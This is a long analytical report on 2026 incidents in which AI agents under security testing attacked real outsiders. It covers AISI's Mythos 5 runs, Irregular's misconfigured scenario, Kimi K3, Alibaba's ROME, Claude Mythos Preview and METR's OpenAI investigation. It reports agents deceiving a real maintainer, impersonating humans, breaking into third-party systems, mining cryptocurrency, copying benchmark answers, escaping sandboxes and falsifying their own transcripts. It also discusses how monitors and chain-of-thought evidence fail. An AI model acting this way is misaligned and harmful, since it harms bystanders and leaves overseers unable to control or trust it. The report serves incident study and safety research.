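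The user's caution also limited the damage. Gooding reports that the GitHub user who raised the alarm, evidently Demir, had tested the code in an isolated container. The agent could briefly run commands there, but it found no credentials and did not get out. If he had tested the code directly on his own computer, the agent would have had access to it.

### Deception of real people

AISI refers cautiously to "potentially deceptive behaviours" in its blog post but is blunter in the technical report. In a passage quoted by Liu and Gold (2026), AISI calls this the first time it has seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person without prompting. AISI believes the deception emerged because the agent was looking for any way to complete its task.

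The agent may have thought it was fooling a fictional character, so the word "potentially" makes sense as a comment on its state of mind. The word is less apt as a description of what happened to Demir, who began to doubt a correct judgement after the agent told him things that its own reasoning shows it knew to be false.

According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers in UK government hacking test*, AISI regards deception of humans as the main difference from the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. It also notes that the deception METR had previously documented targeted automated graders. METR's later report on the OpenAI breach makes this distinction slightly less clear, because one agent in that breach passed off a malicious change as temporary diagnostics. But METR described nothing like a sustained campaign to win over a particular person.

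Outside experts mostly shared AISI's concern. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the agent had moved from autonomous hacking to "interactive deception". The security expert Maxie Reynolds was struck by how strategically it had tried to trick the student. Piergiorgio Ladisa, who researches supply-chain security, pointed out that human hackers had already tried to trick a maintainer into accepting malicious code. Ladisa worries that agents could make such attempts on a much larger scale. Gooding adds that open-source maintainers judge a stranger's code partly by the contributor's history and by what other users say, and that an agent can fake both.

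The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. For this incident, that theory would have to explain Demir's emails, the archived messages and GitHub's decision to suspend the fake accounts. It would also have to explain why a government institute would embarrass itself to promote someone else's product.

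### How separate runs came to cooperate

AISI had isolated the runs from one another, but they could all reach GitHub. In one run, Mythos 5 left a working GitHub credential in a public place. Agents in other runs found it and took control of the account, and agents used a shared repository as a message board. One agent posted rules there for the others, with advice on how to avoid using up their shared allowance of GitHub requests, and asked them to post any solutions they found.

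AISI's agents did this on a public website, where anyone could have found the credential and the instructions. OpenAI's agents had done much the same with an internal package server a few weeks earlier.

The run that exposed the credential also had the widest technical reach. The agent placed harmful package information where one of GitHub's automated services would process it, and the agent's code ran in at least 53 containers operated by GitHub. AISI found no evidence that the code escaped the containers or compromised GitHub's underlying systems. When GitHub suspended the account, the agent posed as a human and appealed.

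The decisions to attack outsiders in the 10 runs were not independent, because later agents found accounts and instructions that earlier ones had left for them. If the first agent had left nothing behind, there might have been fewer such runs.

### What Mythos 5 made of the maintainer

In August, AISI could not say whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The agent called them "personas", as if the test's designers had invented them, but in its reasoning it also considered whether its environment was real.

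According to The Record, the smaller model that Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's chain of thought at one point stopped summarising and refused to help with social engineering, account compromise or evasion of security measures. AISI took this as support for the view that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal suggests that the reasoning contained an explicit plan to mislead someone. It is little evidence of whether Mythos 5 believed that person was real, because a plan to fool a fictional maintainer would read much the same.

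AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later tested the question directly in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, making use of the summaries that long runs depend on. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the harness periodically has it summarise its progress and continue from the summary. In the original run, these summaries contained words such as "persona" and "sim", so the agent's mistake, once made, could reappear in later stages as an established fact.

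The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted its harmful code and replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary, and a simulator produced the results of its actions so that it could not affect anyone. In separate trials, they only asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer.

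With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 reruns, counting preparation of further harmful steps as continuing. After the researchers added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 reruns.

A false belief about the maintainer cannot fully explain the attack, because Mythos 5 continued it even in conditions where it could correctly identify who would be harmed. The ban changed the model's behavior far more than the facts did. Anthropic found something similar with Opus 4.7, which mostly ignored evidence that a company was real but stayed off the company's site when the user forbade it to touch the site.

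Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 itself are harder to reconcile with AISI's, because the agent never uploaded its package by the original route once it was told outright that the host was live. The difference may come from how the agent received this information. Anthropic also found that reminders became much less effective within three turns, and a sentence in the middle of a long summary may have had little effect from the start.

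When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often said no and gave bad reasons. They catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which Mythos 5 interpreted as bait. Many programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. Mythos 5 also argued that the project's theme matched the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. Sometimes it reasoned that no responsible tester would have it target a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger.

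Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because the agent's conclusions depended partly on what would let it continue its task. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability probably does not explain why Mythos 5 made them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they lack the information about training needed to confirm this.

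Other models behaved similarly in the reruns, though less consistently. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently continued the attack in conditions where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 never did. The result partly depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack.

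### Why the agents went beyond the test

AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors. They include the disabled safeguards, the deliberate internet access and the lack of explicit prohibitions, according to Pinsent Masons. AISI's blog post also discusses the agent's persistence, the task's difficulty, errors in the prompt and the lack of monitoring designed for the evaluation.

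Willison was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing. With the classifiers disabled as well, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets. This is a fair criticism of AISI's planning, but the set-up only made the attacks possible. AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs, so something else must explain why a few agents attempted attacks and most did not.

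AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, a post on AISI's blog reported that agents had cheated in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. Cheating in a test is much less serious than attacking a third party, but it gave AISI reason to revisit its judgement, because it showed that AISI could not rely on agents to complete tasks in the intended way.

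In the two most serious runs, the prompt mistakenly ruled out the intended way into the network. An agent that respected this exclusion had good reason to think the challenge was impossible without an unusual approach, and Mythos 5 later cited the lack of other ways in as evidence that the maintainer must be part of the exercise. If Mythos 5 did leave the intended target alone because of the exclusion, it was strangely selective, since it obeyed a mistaken written limit and then attacked people whom nobody had thought to exclude.

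AISI reports that agents also took unsanctioned action in some runs without the error, where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

**AISI did not instruct the agents to leave outsiders alone.** It explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The later experiment suggests that a clear prohibition would have prevented much of the harm, though in three of 25 reruns Mythos 5 attacked despite it. The prohibition might work better in a prompt at the start than in a section of a summary, but Järviniemi and colleagues did not test this.

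**Persistence.** AISI says the agent took these actions fundamentally to complete its task. This fits the 34.5-hour run, in which the agent tried another approach after each setback. It also fits what the agent did after Demir's warning, when a human attacker might well have given up on that project because the other side had found the code and said so publicly.

### Detection and containment

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the harmful code it had submitted on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

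AISI responded quickly once it discovered the unsanctioned activity, but the discovery came late. The activity had started on 25 July, and AISI had no real-time monitoring that could block the agents' actions. Its general monitoring picked up traffic from Tor, which the agent was using to get past some of GitHub's restrictions. An agent that had tried to deceive people over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

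AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages, using automated scanning and expert reading. It also began scanning about 40,000 earlier samples for similar behaviour. GitHub helped AISI remove what the agents had left on the site and notify the users they had contacted. AISI informed the model developers, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. The Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately tell The Record whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act.

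### How likely is this elsewhere?

AISI urges caution because it saw only a small number of events, under very specific conditions that its own choices had partly created. Members of the public cannot use these models with the same settings. AISI found no real-world harm from these events, though it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects outside the test. In August, it could not say how often agents would behave like this in other circumstances.

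To get a better idea, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers measured how often the agent tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider instead:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
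| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These figures come from exercises designed to recreate the pressures of the incident, so they are weak evidence about ordinary work. In those exercises, though, the behaviour clearly did not happen by chance. When Mythos 5 did not attack, a practical obstacle was usually the reason, such as failing to open an account. It might well have attacked more often if the obstacles had been smaller.

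The low figures for the newest Anthropic models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Those models often raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their alignment, which may be why they behaved well. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may instead have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet.

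## Shorter cases at OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba and Anthropic

On 4 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during a hacking test. The test came from Irregular, the company whose environments had let Anthropic's agents onto the internet. Meta and Google have since confirmed similar break-ins during Irregular's tests. Agents running models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Anthropic also reached beyond other sandboxes, in one case because the tester had asked the agent to do so.

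### OpenAI: a website with the target's name

OpenAI's models had to find hidden information by exploiting weaknesses in a simulated environment. They were told they had no internet access, but according to OpenAI (2026), a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. One model found the real website, mistook it for part of the exercise and exploited a basic vulnerability. It also found credentials for the site and used them to operate it.

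Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data by the time of the disclosure, but its audit was still under way. OpenAI did not name the model or explain how it knew that the model had mistaken the site for a simulated one. Anthropic had made a similar claim about its own models in July, and later acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements of belief.

OpenAI learned of the break-in, its second incident, from Irregular on 29 July. Anthropic had told Irregular about the problem two days earlier, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The problem came to light because OpenAI's first disclosure, about Hugging Face, had prompted Anthropic to search its records.

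In the same post, OpenAI described the two of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test that GPT-5.6 Sol took. The agents in that test had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left in public and used it to check whether a machine in the simulated environments fetched updates from outside. It also tried to get around account and usage limits, and registered accounts with outside services. Separately, it made a server on its own test machine reachable from the internet, holding attack code meant for a program in the simulated environments. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outsider's machine contacted the server. In both cases GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to complete its task, but the task did not require either action.

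### Meta: a spokesperson's statement

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August in a short statement that gave much less detail than OpenAI did. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". The model, Muse Spark 1.1, then exploited a security vulnerability in another company's systems. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), its task was to hack into a fictitious company, but it broke into a real one whose website used the same name.

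The damage is uncertain. According to The News, The Information cited unnamed sources in reporting that the model altered the company's internal systems. The part of Meta's statement that Willison quotes confirms the break-in but doesn't mention alterations. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta told the BBC it was investigating and planned to publish more once it had established the facts.

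Meta also did not say in its statement how it found out about the break-in. Irregular later said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, so Meta probably learned of the break-in from Irregular, roughly a week before confirming it. Meta confirmed the case on the day The Information published its story.

In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's sandboxing, its ability to detect unusual behaviour in real time and its process for approving reduced safeguards in tests. The letter says the model gained "unauthorized internet access". Nobody had meant the model to have that access, but it did not have to break anything to get it.

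### Irregular's part in four companies' incidents

Irregular is a three-year-old startup with offices in Israel and the United States. Developers hire it to test models for security risks before release. It usually has two or three days to run at least thousands of simulated attacks.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get at sensitive data in a production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and believed no real organisation used it, but they missed a little-known website that did. The instructions gave the model the name and the simulated target's internal addresses. In nearly all runs the model kept to those addresses, but in a handful it targeted the real site.

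Irregular says different models targeted this site and the problem affected several customers, so agents from more than one developer evidently attacked it. In one run, an agent strayed to another site with a similar name and picked up credentials that somebody had posted there publicly.

Google was the last of the four known customers to come forward. On 18 September it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, as Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports. This was also a capture-the-flag exercise with a fictional company that shared a real one's name. Irregular told Sabin that the cause was the same as in the other developers' cases:

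| Developer | Public confirmation | What its agents did in Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Broke into real companies and published a harmful software package |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Exploited a website and used its credentials |
| Meta | 5 August | Exploited a vulnerability at one company |
| Google | 18 September | Entered one company's system by guessing passwords and two others with credentials from a public repository |

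According to Sabin, Gemini stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real, but it had already gained access by then. Anthropic's internal research model had stopped in a similar way, but it rarely did so when Anthropic reran the decision, so stopping once is weak evidence that a model will reliably stop.

The cases that Irregular's customers disclosed should be counted separately, although Irregular argues that they are "not materially separate incidents" because they share one underlying issue. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejects that argument in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." The agents harmed different organisations in different ways, and a shared company name does not explain why Mythos 5 published a harmful package or why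 Anthropic's research model scanned thousands of targets. Irregular's account concentrates on the name and barely discusses those two cases. It also mentions only two outside websites in the scenario with the shared name, while Google's agents alone entered the systems of three companies.

Four developers reported agents attacking real companies within about seven weeks. They had all used the same supplier, with the same fault in its environments, so their reports are not four independent warnings. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) concludes that the pattern was mostly a problem with one supplier and not with the capability of four models. The paper dates all the incidents to May, which cannot be right for the harmful package, since it appeared in July.

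The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* attributes the failures both to an error by Irregular and to the models' actions, which compounded it. Models from four developers hacked real organisations under similar conditions, so the behaviour is unlikely to have come from a peculiarity in one developer's training.

Irregular disagrees, saying the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour because the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could easily exploit it. This is a good argument about capabilities but a weaker one about behaviour, because an agent still needs permission to use a weak password. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.7 had recognised the company as real and carried on.

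Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. That rate depends on how often an agent comes across a real site and how often it then attacks. Anthropic's reruns suggest that coming across a real site is the rare part, since Opus 4.7 engaged the real company's site in most of them. A longer test, or a fictional name that matched a better-known website, might have produced many more attacks.

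Irregular says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on how these evaluations, which typically used the internet, would run. Irregular may have regarded a connection as a normal part of the test while the developers assumed there was none. In that case, neither would have had a reason to question the set-up, and the failure would have involved a misunderstanding as well as a "misconfiguration".

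One mistake at Irregular exposed outsiders to agents from several developers at once. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) fairly calls this a single point of failure. Sharing a supplier also helped in one way, because Anthropic's search of its own records alerted Irregular, which could then warn everyone else. Google's incidents were about two months old by then.

The arrangement did not work as well for the public, because each customer decided when to disclose and Irregular kept quiet about those that had not. In early August, a spokesperson declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. If Irregular had notified all the relevant developers in late July, as it later said, it already knew about Google by then.

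Declining to answer is consistent with the confidentiality a supplier may owe its customers. Irregular's own account, published later in August, is harder to defend. At the top, the company says it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but further down it refers to "some of the relevant parties". Only the second version was accurate, because Google did not confirm its incidents until more than a month later.

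Irregular has disabled the scenario and promised more manual review of what models do. It also plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, because new websites appear all the time. Woodward points out that this check would help only if the real site appeared after the engineers chose the name, and Irregular has not made clear whether it did. Irregular says monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design. That applies less to the agents' connections than to their commands, since traffic to an outside address is suspicious in any test that is supposed to have no internet access.

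### Moonshot: an answer key on GitHub

The American startup Frontier Security was testing how well Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could do defensive security work. In early August, the startup published what happened. Moonshot neither ran the test nor disclosed it, and Irregular had no part in the case.

Frontier expected its sandbox to prevent outside access. According to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026), the settings let some traffic out, including connections to GitHub. Kimi K3 probed its environment, found that it could reach GitHub, and downloaded the benchmark's official repository. It then searched the files for solutions instead of working through the challenges.

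The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) calls this an escape but also explains that the agent didn't hack anyone. The agent downloaded public files and changed nothing on GitHub, so the incident is at most a borderline containment failure. It mainly damaged the test, since copied answers don't measure a model's skill. This is ordinary reward hacking, and a scorer that checked only the answers could easily have missed it. Frontier now recommends that testers examine what a model did as well as its final answer.

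Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, a free testing framework from AISI, and the two organisations disagree about who was responsible for the gap. Frontier says it did not deliberately enable internet access. AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users must configure the framework themselves.

Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*, writes that Inspect can run an agent without any sandbox, but that its standard container sandbox restricts internet access by default. Users can override the default settings, and AISI does so in some of its own tests. If this is correct, the open connection probably came from settings that somebody had changed or supplied separately, which would support AISI. Frontier could still argue that a tool for testing hackers should make it harder to open a connection by accident.

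Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also blames the model. He told Wired that Kimi's behaviour suggested it lacked the "internal guardrails" of other models. That comparison is doubtful, because OpenAI's agents, whose developer trains its models to refuse harmful requests, broke into another company partly to look for solutions to their exercises. Kimi K3 may well have weaker safeguards, but taking an answer key from a public website does not show that.

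Kimi K3's availability is a better reason for concern. Anyone can download the model and run it as Frontier did, whereas the models in the other cases were unreleased or ran with some safeguards switched off. If Moonshot found a serious fault in Kimi K3, it could not recall the copies people already had, but OpenAI could shut down the research model that had attacked Hugging Face.

### Alibaba: cryptocurrency mining during training

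The earliest of these cases involved ROME, an AI model that an Alibaba team trained for long programming jobs. It is also the only one in which nobody was testing the model's hacking skill. The team describes it in *Let It Flow* (December 2025), a paper mostly about how to build and train such an agent.

The team trained ROME by reinforcement learning, using three programs. ROLL ran the training and started many tasks at once, ROCK ran each task in its own sandbox, and iFlow CLI was the harness.

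The first sign of trouble came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which was outside this system. It reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected misconfigured network controls or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred across several training runs without a clear pattern.

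The researchers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the records showed that the agent had started the steps that produced it. In one case, the agent had opened a connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside address. Such a connection can let someone at the other end control the machine, and filters on incoming traffic do little to stop it because it starts from inside. The agent had also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

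Nobody had prompted the agent to take either action, and its tasks did not require them. The team infers that both were side effects of training an agent to use tools on its own, and that they were instrumental, meaning that they served as a means to some other goal. Money, computing power and a connection to the outside would be useful for many goals, so an agent might seek them whatever its task.

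The match in timing is good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic. An intruder would have had no reason to act only when the agent was running code. A harmful software package could have produced the same pattern if it started mining whenever the agent installed it, but that explanation fits less well with records of the agent taking the steps itself.

The evidence for an instrumental motive is much weaker. Such a motive would mean that the agent expected the coins or the connection to help it do something, and the team published no reasoning from the agent that shows this. Mining also used computing power that the training needed, and nothing in the team's account suggests that mining improved the agent's scores.

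The mining may have other explanations. Many online texts describe attackers who take over cloud computers, open a way back in and install mining software. A model trained on such texts might reproduce the pattern while exploring a command line, without any plan for the money. Training could also have accidentally reinforced mining, if the agent mined in episodes where it completed its task.

The team left out much of what an outsider would need to choose between these explanations. Its account does not establish what tasks the agent had in those episodes, how often the mining occurred, how much it earned, who would have received the money, or who, if anyone, was at the other end of the outside connection. The researchers responded by adding safety examples to the model's training data, which was sensible whatever the cause.

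OpenAI's early warnings also came from training runs without a hacking task. In one, an agent tried to misuse OpenAI's package server to get files for its spreadsheet, so its reason was easy to see. ROME's agent, by contrast, had no obvious use for cryptocurrency in a programming task.

### Anthropic: an escape on request

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. It includes a test in which an early version of the model was told to try to escape a sandbox. The model escaped and emailed a researcher.

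The model was instructed to try to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The computer was supposed to reach only a few approved services. The model developed a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, then sent the message. The researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email.

The request therefore covered both the escape and the email. It also covered the exploit, since the model needed some way out and nobody had told it which to use. The model arguably gained more access than it needed to send one message, but that is a minor excess in a test of whether it could get out.

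Without being asked, the model then posted details of its exploit on several websites that were public but hard to find. Anthropic interpreted this as the model's attempt to demonstrate its success, and called it concerning. The posts added little for the researcher, because the email had already proved that the model had escaped. But they could have shown a stranger how to get around a protection that Anthropic was using.

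The test is good evidence that the model could break out of that sandbox, but almost no evidence about whether it would have tried without the instruction. The posts are better evidence of its judgement, because there the model chose to do more than its instructions asked.

### Which barriers failed

OpenAI's, Meta's and Moonshot's models each used a connection that their testers did not know about or did not intend, without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox. OpenAI's and Meta's models then broke into real systems, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 only downloaded public files. Closing the connection would have prevented all three cases.

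Claude Mythos Preview broke through a barrier because it was asked to escape. It later published posts that no one had requested, but this took no further hacking because it already had internet access.

ROME's agent is the hardest to classify. It went beyond its intended sandbox without being asked to, which puts it closest to a broken barrier. But the team does not describe a software flaw that the agent exploited to get out. The agent may have opened an outgoing connection that the controls allowed, in which case the barrier was partly missing. A firewall alert led the team to investigate the agent.

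## How the incidents were investigated and how reliable the records are

Alibaba's researchers had to match firewall alerts with training records to identify their own agent as the source of the traffic. Investigators of the other incidents had to do similar work on a much larger scale, combining several kinds of records that each had gaps.

### What each kind of record can establish

| Record | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
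|---|---|---|
| Network and server logs | When one machine contacted another, with which login, and often what it requested | Which agent was responsible, if several shared a login, and why it acted |
| Transcripts | Which commands an agent issued and what results it received | What happened outside the agent's view |
| Chain of thought | What the agent wrote about its plans and doubts | Whether those were the real reasons for its actions |
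| Messages between agents | Who shared a discovery or gave an assignment | Whether other agents acted on it |
| The victim's forensics | Which systems and data the attacker reached | Who the attacker was and what task it had |

To Hugging Face, hundreds of separate runs looked like one attacker. Even a complete transcript records only what the agent saw, so AISI could not tell from its transcripts whether people had opened the files its agent sent them.

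Two records that agree are most convincing when different organisations hold them, because an agent that can change one can rarely change both.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced the most detailed outside reconstruction of any of these incidents. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to OpenAI's offices, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, joined them. On 29 July, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

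The investigators planned to stay for two days. They began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board, and OpenAI soon gave them about 200 more transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were fragments of roughly 5,900 files that agents had split up to share. About 63,000 were individual messages.

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. On a second visit, in early August, the investigators tested how much this selection had missed. They took a random sample of messages and searched their collection for the agents that had written them. They found the agents for only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

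For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to an agent in the collection. They concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity and that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of it. Some of the rest was lost when containers restarted.

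If the investigators had stopped after two days instead of making extra visits, they would have had to base their conclusions on less than a third of the activity, chosen by the company they were investigating.

The investigators also had to estimate when individual actions happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The general order of events is therefore reliable, though it is sometimes hard to tell which of two agents made a discovery first. METR relied partly on the two companies' timelines for what happened inside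 Hugging Face's systems.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

The agents ran small tests of falsifying their own records, which affected at least 96 transcripts (about 7%). One of these transcripts contains a word that the displayed command could not have produced.

An earlier search for deception had missed all of these changes. METR found them only on the third visit, and even its dedicated search missed some, including a test by the agent that had started the message board. The true share is therefore probably higher than 7%.

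A perfectly falsified transcript would show no sign of tampering. METR argues that the gap between crude tests and perfect concealment is so wide that it would have expected to see some attempts in between. It saw none, and it noticed no messages in which agents said they had succeeded, though it did not search for them thoroughly. This is a good argument for the week of the attack. Hugging Face's records support it, because an agent that falsified its own transcript would not have changed the victim's logs.

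The message board's contents are harder to verify. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator access to the computers it ran on. METR considers it unlikely that agents changed the messages, since they had little reason to, but cannot rule it out.

### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments a model processes, so the three investigators could not have read them all in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI. The model's classifiers interfered with the work at first, as commercial safeguards had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI gave the investigators a version without classifiers.

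The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and METR could check only part of this by hand. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would not have made most of these mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One analysis agent summarised the malicious code change labelled as temporary diagnostics without making clear that the label was deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

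METR saw no sign that its AI analysts had lied. But it cannot rule this out, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which it used as an analyst, had taken part in the attack. METR also worries that reading about cooperation between agents might have encouraged the analysts to cover for one another.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A sympathetic analyst would probably play down deception, so METR's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is among the least reliable. The finding that agents knew the attack was out of scope is more reliable, because it goes against the analyst's bias and the agents' own words support it. METR also suspects that its analysts made the agents' cooperation sound more impressive than it was.

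### Limits set by OpenAI, and the critics

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier training incidents and the later attack on its own infrastructure. The scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nor did it include OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the company's response.

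The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, so they could not test whether it would do the same again under different instructions.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased many of the others. METR kept the right to describe the general terms of the work and to say whether important material was missing. It reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the published report acknowledges.

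Critics complained that the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow. They pointed out that using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst would fail badly if AI agents ever conspired with one another. Some refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and decides whether the same people may investigate the next incident. They would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn once they learned that agents had been coordinating before the period they were allowed to study in detail.

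METR says it took no payment apart from the credits, but that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It admits these concerns influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions, but stands by its answers to the seven questions.

As critics have said, OpenAI had too much control over METR's inquiry for it to be fully independent. But withdrawing would have been worse, because the public would then have had only OpenAI's account of the agents' motives. METR reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about those motives, so OpenAI evidently did not dictate the answers. There is still little to check OpenAI's account against on the questions it excluded from the inquiry.

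### How far to trust written reasoning

Most of the evidence about motives comes from the agents' chains of thought. Motives matter because they affect the remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action does not by itself show that a model is misaligned, since the model may have had a benign reason. A simple technical filter may be enough to stop a confused model, but one that is deliberately subverting its developer will find a way around it. The post calls telling such cases apart "model forensics".

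A model's written reasons can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. These models are now old, but the result is a reason not to treat a motive as absent just because an agent never wrote it down.

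Written reasoning can still be very useful for catching misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught much more cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when they used the monitor to penalise the model during training, the model learned to cheat without writing about it.

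How a developer trains a model therefore affects how reliable its reasoning is as evidence. OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, and METR suspects this is why the agents at Hugging Face wrote so openly. Many of them wanted to falsify their recorded actions. METR found no evidence that any tried to disguise its reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The reasoning of Anthropic's models may be less reliable. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August assessment, lists as one problem that Anthropic had exposed the chain of thought to "grading pressure" quite a lot.

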